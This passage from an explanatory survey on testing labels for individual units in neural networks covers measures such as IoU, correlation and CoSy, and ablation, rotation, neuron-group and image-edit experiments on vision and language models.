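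Oikarinen and colleagues therefore compared the measures again on units with known answers, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each unit stands for one class. They scored every unit with every label on a list and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and IoU and F1 0.81. The share of firings where the label applies reached 0.67. They suggest that IoU does worse than correlation because a yes-or-no threshold discards information, and no single threshold suits all units. Cosine similarity also has a weakness, since it depends heavily on a unit's average activation. Correlation subtracts the average first, which makes it the safest choice of the three.

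### Drawing pictures of the label

All these measures need to know which images the label applies to. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, avoid the need for annotations by having a text-to-image model draw the label. For "submarine", for instance, the model generates 50 pictures of submarines. The network then processes these pictures and a control set of real photographs, usually the validation images of its own training dataset. Each activation map is reduced to its average, and two scores compare the results:

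- AUC is the probability that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random control photograph, so 0.5 is chance.
- MAD, the mean activation difference, is the average for the generated pictures minus the average for the control photographs, divided by the standard deviation of the latter.

Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output units of four ImageNet networks, where the right label is known. The true labels had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random labels had average AUCs of 0.44 to 0.49.

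Kopf and colleagues describe network dissection and compositional explanations but did not score either. They compared newer methods, mainly INVERT, CLIP-Dissect and MILAN. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, the average AUC was 0.94 for INVERT, 0.92 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.65 for MILAN. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. MILAN may be at a disadvantage because it produces labels that are hard to draw, such as "white areas". Scores were generally lower in earlier layers, where units tend to respond to simple patterns.

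A single-concept label like "airplane" would be easy to test in this way, but a formula like "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" would be harder. To test the formula, one could draw water and rivers separately, in blue and in other colours, and compare the unit's responses.

CoSy can give a high score to a label that is too narrow, which is the opposite of the human ratings' weakness. If a unit responds to all cats and its label is "black cat", every generated picture shows a cat, so the score is high. The control photographs may include tabby cats that also activate the unit, but too few to lower the score much. Both AUC and MAD fail the missing-labels test for this reason. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining generated pictures, to catch labels that are too broad, with real photographs, to catch labels that are too narrow.

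### Scores over the whole range of activations

Scores for network dissection and compositional explanations come from Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They used correlation, computed over ImageNet's validation photographs. SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image, judged where each label applied. The results for the last block of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet include:

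| Method | Form of the label | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | one concept | 0.124 |
| INVERT | one concept | 0.187 |
| CLIP-Dissect | one concept | 0.190 |
| Linear explanations, using SigLIP | one concept | 0.241 |
| Compositional explanations | formula of three concepts | 0.140 |
| INVERT | formula | 0.234 |

All of these correlations are low. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in activation that a label accounts for, so a label with a correlation of 0.124 accounts for about 1.5%. Formulas of three concepts correlated with activation only slightly better than single concepts did, although they raise IoU considerably.

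The comparison puts both methods at a disadvantage, however. Units in the late layers of an ImageNet network often respond to things like animal species, for which Broden has few words, and Oikarinen and colleagues think the methods might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on Places365. Both methods are also designed to describe only the strongest activations, whereas correlation depends on all of them. The scores were even lower in a vision transformer, at 0.034 and 0.047, but its units give one number per image, which the researchers had to copy to every position to make the methods run.

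The same study shows how people could replace SigLIP as the judge. Asking three raters about each of the 50,000 validation photographs would cost about $600 per label. A small random sample doesn't work because most concepts are so rare that the sample may not contain them. The researchers instead favour photographs where the unit's activation and SigLIP's estimate are both far from average, and weight the answers to correct for this. This method needs about 30 times fewer photographs to reach the same accuracy.

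The other problem is that individual raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 photographs, a rater with that error rate would report it in about 6,500 photographs that lack it and 43 that contain it. The study therefore combines each answer with a prior probability that the concept is present, which is low for most photographs. Testing a label with two raters and 90 photographs costs $0.72.

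Oikarinen and colleagues used this procedure to compare the five single-concept methods that had scored best when evaluated with SigLIP. Network dissection was not among them, so the raters did not evaluate it. Linear explanations again came first. This is reassuring because that method uses SigLIP to produce its labels, so its earlier lead might have come from being evaluated with the same model.

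The ranking of labelling methods can depend heavily on the test. *LINE* (April 2026) introduces a method in which a language model proposes labels and a text-to-image model generates pictures of them. The method then picks the label whose pictures activate the unit most. The paper compares it with three others by CoSy and by correlation. In two ResNets trained on Places365, LINE had the highest CoSy AUC (0.93 and 0.94), while an older method, Describe-and-Dissect, had 0.85 and 0.84. Describe-and-Dissect had the highest correlation in both networks. Its labels tend to be broad, such as "various perched creatures", and CoSy penalises broad labels more than narrow ones.

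LINE also searches for labels in much the same way as CoSy tests them, and both used the same image generator. When the researchers gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores dropped but stayed above those of the other methods, and its correlation scores hardly changed. A CoSy score is therefore less convincing if the labelling method uses the same generator as CoSy.

### A minimum test for a label

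A basic test needs a few thousand images that played no part in choosing the label, including plenty on which the unit does not fire. For each image, record whether the unit fires and whether the label applies. Then do the same for at least one broader and one narrower label. Suppose a unit fires on 400 of 10,000 new photographs (the numbers are invented):

| Label | Applies to | Applies and unit fires | Share of firings | Share of labelled images | IoU | Correlation |
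|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| indoor scene | 5,000 | 380 | 95% | 8% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| lamp | 1,000 | 240 | 60% | 24% | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| table lamp | 300 | 210 | 53% | 70% | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| brass table lamp | 40 | 36 | 9% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

A test based only on the images that activate the unit most strongly would select "indoor scene", and one based only on images of the labelled concept would select "brass table lamp". IoU and correlation are both highest for "table lamp". Reporting the two shares as well shows that this label is still flawed, because almost half of the unit's firings are unrelated to table lamps.

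The next question is whether the difference could be luck. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive how far a score on a sample of images can be from the true value. For IoU, the margin is

√( ln(2k / δ) / 2N ),

where k is the number of labels compared, δ is the accepted risk of error, and N is the number of images where the unit fires or the label applies. With four labels and a 5% risk, the margin is 0.07 for "table lamp" (N = 490) and 0.05 for "lamp" (N = 1,160). The IoUs of 0.43 and 0.21 are much further apart than that, so "table lamp" really is the better label. If the same images had also served to pick the label from 1,198 concepts, the margin for "table lamp" would grow to 0.10. N has to count images and not pixels, because the formula assumes independent observations.

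Another useful check is whether the labelling method would choose the same label again. Yan and colleagues test this by bootstrapping: they draw a new probe dataset at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and label the unit again. After many rounds, they obtain a set of candidate labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the method chooses "lamp" in 60 rounds out of 100 and "bed" in 35, reporting only "lamp" hides the uncertainty about the label.

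Finally, a wrong label can pass all these checks if the object it names usually appears beside whatever the unit responds to. *LINE* tests for this by using an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from a photograph while leaving the rest of the scene in place. Erasing a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another reduced the activations of the units with those labels almost to zero. The editing model sometimes fails to remove the object or leaves traces that could themselves affect the unit. A sensible control is to erase a different object of similar size from the same photograph. For example, a unit labelled "lamp" was responding to the lamp if erasing it stops the unit firing but erasing the bedside clock does not.

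## Testing what the network does with a labelled unit

A label can predict when a unit fires without showing how later layers use the unit. To find out, researchers change the unit, or change the input in a way that should affect it, and observe how the network's output changes. Most of these experiments assume that a single unit is a natural thing to change, and that assumption also needs testing.

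### Are single units special?

A layer of 256 units produces 256 numbers at every position, which we can treat as a point in a 256-dimensional space. Each unit is one axis of this space, and a weighted mixture of units is a direction in it. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the space of AlexNet's fifth layer, they replaced its axes with random directions, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80%.

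With only two units, whose values are a and b, a rotation by 45 degrees gives the new values

(a − b) / √2 and (a + b) / √2.

The full experiment does the same in 256 dimensions, using a random rotation matrix whose transpose undoes the rotation. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations and found fewer detectors as the rotation grew. Because the network's predictions stayed the same throughout, they concluded that a network can be accurate without interpretable units.

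Random mixtures are a weak comparison, so the experiment cannot rule out that some other directions match concepts better than units do. The squared weights in each mixture add up to 1, so with 256 units a typical weight is about 1/√256 = 1/16. A random mixture therefore contains a little of most units and is very unlikely to combine only the lamp units.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* suggests that the axes are special because the ReLU sets negative values to zero in each unit separately. Suppose two units have the values 1 and −1. If the ReLU comes first, they become 1 and 0, and a 45-degree rotation then gives 0.71 and 0.71. If the rotation comes first, it gives 1.41 and 0, which the ReLU does not change. The order matters for a rotation, but not for swapping two units or multiplying one by a positive number. This explanation does not apply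 to a layer without a ReLU.

The same study repeated the rotation experiment on three ImageNet networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the share of interpretable units fell as before. It did not fall in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no ReLU there. Both networks had far fewer interpretable units to begin with, so the share had less room to fall. It is still worth running the rotation test before labelling units in a layer without a ReLU.

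### Several units for one concept

Network dissection takes a unit and looks for the best concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, took a concept and looked for the best combination of units. Their main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and they used the 682 Broden concepts that have outlines. Each unit gets a weight for the concept. At each position, the program adds up the weights of the units that fire there:

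total = Σ w_k · [unit k fires].

If the total is above zero, the position counts as part of the concept. The program learns the weights from training images, using the usual threshold of the top 0.5% for each unit. Fong and Vedaldi then compared the combination with the best single unit on images not used to choose either. They also compared the two on recognising whether an image contained the concept at all, this time with all 1,189 usable concepts. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single unit.

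| AlexNet layer | Locating the concept | Recognising that it is present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Most of the exceptions were very small objects or concepts with so few training images that the weights overfitted. In the fifth layer, locating a concept worked best with about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Recognising a concept took more units for most categories, with little improvement beyond 50.

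These results are good evidence that a single unit rarely contains everything a layer represents about a concept. The locating test slightly overstates accuracy, because it uses only images that contain the concept and so ignores false alarms in all other images. The recognition test does include images without the concept, and combinations of units did better there too. Neither test shows that the network itself combines the units in this way, because the weights come from a separate training procedure, which can use information that the later layers ignore.

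Fong and Vedaldi also found that one unit is often the best match for several concepts. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because the fifth layer has 256 units for 682 concepts, an average of 2.7 concepts per unit. A unit that matches several concepts is not always polysemantic. Unit 66, for example, matches sheep, horses and cows well, and Fong and Vedaldi describe it as selective for the torso of a farm animal.

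Single-unit scores are still useful. In the fifth layer, a unit's IoU with a concept was significantly correlated with its positive weight in the combination for 82% of concepts, so the units that network dissection would pick out tend to contribute most. Combining units improved scores five- to sixfold for self-supervised networks, compared with two- to fourfold for networks trained on labels. The low detector counts of self-supervised networks in the 2017 comparison may therefore be partly due to their concepts being spread over more units rather than missing.

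### Groups of neurons in language models

Net2Vec needs annotated concepts before it can find a combination of units. Recent work often looks for the combinations first and labels them afterwards. For example, the 2025 search for useful mixtures of units in a ResNet-18 does this for an image network, and *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025; presented at ACL 2026) does it for language models.

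They record the activations of all neurons in one layer for many tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and arrange them in a table A with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. The method then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to the original:

A ≈ Z Y.

Each column of Z gives the weights of the neurons in one group, and Y records how active each group is at each token. The values in Y cannot be negative, so groups can be added but not subtracted. Suppose one group has the weights (2, 1, 0) on three neurons and another has (0, 1, 3). If a token's values in Y are 1 for the first group and 2 for the second, the neurons' activations are (2, 3, 6). The middle neuron belongs to both groups and would look polysemantic on its own, although each group may have a clear meaning.

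The method keeps only the largest weights in each group, and a language model writes a label based on the text where the group is most active. To test the labels, Shafran and colleagues generated new sentences that fitted each label and neutral sentences that did not. More than three quarters of the groups matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones.

They also tested whether the groups influence what the model writes. While the model continued the words "I think that", they amplified or suppressed one group, and another model judged whether the text expressed the group's label and was still fluent. In every tested layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the groups did better than sparse autoencoders, a widely used method for learning directions in a model's activations. They often matched or beat directions computed from sentences written to illustrate the concept. Each score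 is the best across several strengths of both amplification and suppression, and the study used at most 400 groups per layer. The baselines did not include single neurons, so the results do not measure how much grouping neurons helps.

An experiment on the days of the week is more informative about single neurons. In GPT-2 Large, some neurons belonged to the groups for all seven days, and others to only one. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the model's scores for all seven names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to Thursday raised the score for "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered the scores for all the other days except Wednesday, which rose by 0.6. Someone who examined a shared neuron using only sentences about Thursday might label it "Thursday", although it promotes days of the week in general.

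### Removing units from a scene classifier

To learn whether a classifier depends on its units, Bau and colleagues (2020) removed units from the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 scene classifier by setting their output to zero, without retraining the network. For each of the 365 scene classes, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy for that class. They used training images for the ranking and other images to measure the effect of removing sets of units.

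The four most important units for ski resorts had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. This is what happened when Bau and colleagues removed different sets:

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

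The middle column shows balanced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, which is the average of the share of ski resorts the network recognises and the share of other scenes it rejects. Guessing would score 50%. If the network rejects nearly all other scenes, a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. On the same assumption, this falls to 28% without the four units and 7% without the twenty.

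Ski resorts were typical. Averaged over all 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. The network's classification of a given scene therefore depends heavily on a small part of the layer.

This is strong evidence that the units matter, but weaker evidence that their labels are right, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy and looked at the labels afterwards. The snow and mountain labels are convincing, but with hundreds of possible labels, a reader can often find a reason why a unit should matter to a scene. A more general pattern gives the labels some support, since units that were among the four most important for many classes also tended to have higher IoUs.

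Further support came from adversarial attacks, which change an image too slightly for people to notice but enough for the network to misclassify it. When an attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, activation fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas, none of which were in the picture. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those important to the original class or the false one.

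### Why selective units can seem unimportant

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) had reached a seemingly contradictory conclusion in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured each unit's class selectivity by comparing its average activation for the class that activates it most with its average for all other classes. They then removed the unit and measured how much the network's overall performance fell. In a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and this drop in performance was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was again no more harmful than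 removing other units.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which can only memorise the answers, lost accuracy faster as units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the same correct labels, the five that did best on new images were more robust to removal than the five that did worst, so heavy dependence on single units may be a sign of a poor network. They warn that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

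Their measure, class selectivity, differs from a concept label, as they point out. A lamp unit may fire on images of bedrooms, living rooms and hotel rooms, so its class selectivity is low even though "lamp" is a good label for it.

How the damage is measured matters even more. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* reports it class by class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so the average hides this kind of damage almost completely. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy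 on at least one class by over 10 points.

With 365 classes, the accuracy loss in the worst-hit class will be large partly by chance. As a control, the study therefore removed random directions from a rotated version of the layer, and the worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when it removed units. The two studies' results for overall accuracy are also consistent. The more selective a unit was, the less its removal lowered average accuracy and the more it lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class. Concept IoU showed the same pattern, though its link with the loss in the worst-hit class was weaker.

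The most direct evidence that labels are related to function comes from a prediction test in the same study. A simple classifier used a unit's IoU with every Broden concept to predict which scene's classification would worsen most if the unit were removed. The classifier was trained on three copies of the network that had started from different random weights, and it was right for 38.7% of the units in two further copies. Random guessing among the 365 scenes would be right 0.3% of the time. The classifier used all of a unit's IoUs, so a single label would probably predict the scene less accurately.

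Removing one unit can still understate its role if other units do the same job. If a network has dozens of airplane units, losing one might make no visible difference. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites such redundancy as a reason removal experiments are hard to interpret. Removing several units together reduces this problem. In the AlexNet scene classifier, removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had a negligible effect.

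Removing units also cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. The networks did not need class-selective units to perform well, and learning them sometimes made performance worse. This is consistent with the ski resort result, because one network may rely on units that another network can perform well without.

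Finally, the result depends on what replaces the unit's output. Some units rarely output zero, although it seems the obvious replacement. Morcos and colleagues compared zero with the unit's average activation and were surprised to find that the average did more damage. Researchers should report which value they used in a removal experiment, and preferably try both.

### Adding and removing objects in a generator

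Bau and colleagues (2020) ran a matching experiment on a generator that produces pictures of churches. It tests labels more directly, because they chose the units by their IoU before measuring the effect. They removed the 20 units in one layer that best matched "tree" and measured 10,000 generated pictures with a segmentation model. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

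They also set the 20 units that best matched "door" to a high value at chosen positions. Doors appeared in buildings, most easily where there was already a window, and their size and style suited the building. In the sky or on a tree, the same change almost never produced a door. The door units therefore help produce doors, but other parts of the network determine whether one can appear.

Nearly half of the tree area survived the removal of the 20 best tree units, so other units must also contribute to trees. In a second generator, which produces kitchens, unit 314 predicted large windows with 78.2% accuracy, but some pictures had large windows even though the unit was inactive. A label like "tree" is a well-supported description of what these units help to draw, but it does not mean that the generator draws trees only with them.

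### Are interpretable units associated with better answers?

Mu and Andreas studied this question without changing any units. For each unit in their ResNet-18, they computed the network's accuracy on the images where the unit fired. With formulas of up to ten concepts, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.31 with the formula's IoU, and the correlation rose with formula length. IoU therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between units (0.31² ≈ 0.10).

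This does not show that interpretable units improve the answers. A unit that fires on bathrooms may have a high IoU because bathrooms contain many annotated objects, and the network may classify bathrooms accurately even without that unit. Makinwa and colleagues found much weaker correlations using shorter formulas and a slightly different measure of accuracy.

The result was the opposite in a language network that reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Mu and Andreas labelled units in the network's 1,024-unit last hidden layer, using 10,000 sentence pairs as the probe dataset.

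The concepts are simple properties of a pair, such as whether the premise contains the word "man" or whether the hypothesis contains an adjective. There are two concepts for each of the 2,000 most common words and each part of speech, one for each sentence. Four more concepts record whether the sentences share more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words. A unit counts as firing when its value is above zero, and Mu and Andreas left out units that fired on fewer than 500 pairs. The search then works as it does for images, with sentence pairs in place of pixels. These are some of the formulas of up to five concepts, in simplified form:

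| Unit | What the formula describes | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | "nobody" in the hypothesis, with a few exclusions | 0.465 |
| 15 | eating, sitting or sleeping in the hypothesis | 0.239 |
| 133 | words related to "couch", or being indoors, in the hypothesis | 0.202 |
| 870 | mainly "man" in the premise but not in the hypothesis | 0.123 |
| 99 | mainly a large overlap between the sentences | 0.118 |
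| 473 | a noun in the premise, and none of three words in the hypothesis | 0.586 |

Unit 473 has the highest score, but Mu and Andreas call its role unclear. Nearly every premise contains a noun, so the unit's formula is probably true of most pairs and would overlap with any unit that fires often, much like the default labels in image networks.

The other formulas resemble shortcuts. People who wrote contradictions for the training data often used words like "nobody" and "sleeping", so a network can guess "contradiction" from these words without comparing the sentences. With formulas of up to three concepts, IoU had a correlation of −0.60 with accuracy, so the better a simple formula described a unit, the worse the network tended to do when the unit fired. Mu and Andreas explain that a simple rule about words cannot capture real inference, so units that follow such rules tend to lead to wrong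 answers. High interpretability can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on which concepts the formulas can use.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

In both networks, the labelled layer is the last one before the output, so a unit's effect on a class score is its activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to that class. For one pair, unit 870 had an activation of 29.3. Its weights are 0.040 for contradiction and −0.046 for implication, so it raised the contradiction score by 1.2 and lowered the implication score by 1.3. The unit's formula does not cover this pair, because the premise contains "guy" rather than "man", but the pair seems to fit the unit's general pattern.

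Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, object that Mu and Andreas did not validate their formulas and that it is unclear how much a unit affects the output. The objection is fair for the formulas alone, since the search for them does not use the network's output. But the weights show each unit's direct effect, and Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to predict how edits would change the network's answers.

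For images, they looked for units with a large weight for some scene and a formula that suggested a weakness, and then edited a picture to match:

- A unit for water that isn't blue contributes to "swimming hole". When they made the water blue, the prediction changed to "grotto".
- A unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a corridor, the prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

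Mu and Andreas showed the same edited pictures to an AlexNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, all trained on the same scenes. The blue water misled many of the networks, which suggests a bias in the training photographs. The igloo did not have this effect across networks, so they attribute its effect to a peculiarity of the ResNet-18. If the pasted image was too small, the original prediction usually didn't change. When it was large enough, the igloo worked quite reliably, but a similar edit aimed at "fire escape" was less reliable.

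The edits to sentences changed the correct answer and were expected to make the network give a wrong one. In one pair, the premise says that three women are preparing a meal, and the hypothesis says that the ladies are cooking. Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the premise neither implies nor contradicts. The network answered "contradiction", as expected from unit 39. Adding "near a couch" to a hypothesis about women at a table had the same result, consistent with unit 133.

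These edits show that formulas can help people find mistakes they might not have thought to look for. But the examples are hand-picked, with no count of how many attempted edits failed. They also do not show that the labelled unit caused the change. Pasting in an igloo alters many units at once, and the blue water also caused errors in networks that do not contain the unit whose formula suggested the edit. Mu and Andreas's warning against treating formulas as causal proof, which they stress for high-stakes cases such as looking for bias, therefore still applies.

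One could close this gap by pasting the igloo into the corridor while holding the "clean room" unit at the values it had for the original picture. If the network's output returns to "corridor", the unit was necessary for the mistake. If the output is still "clean room", other units are enough to produce the mistake, even though the formula correctly predicted it.
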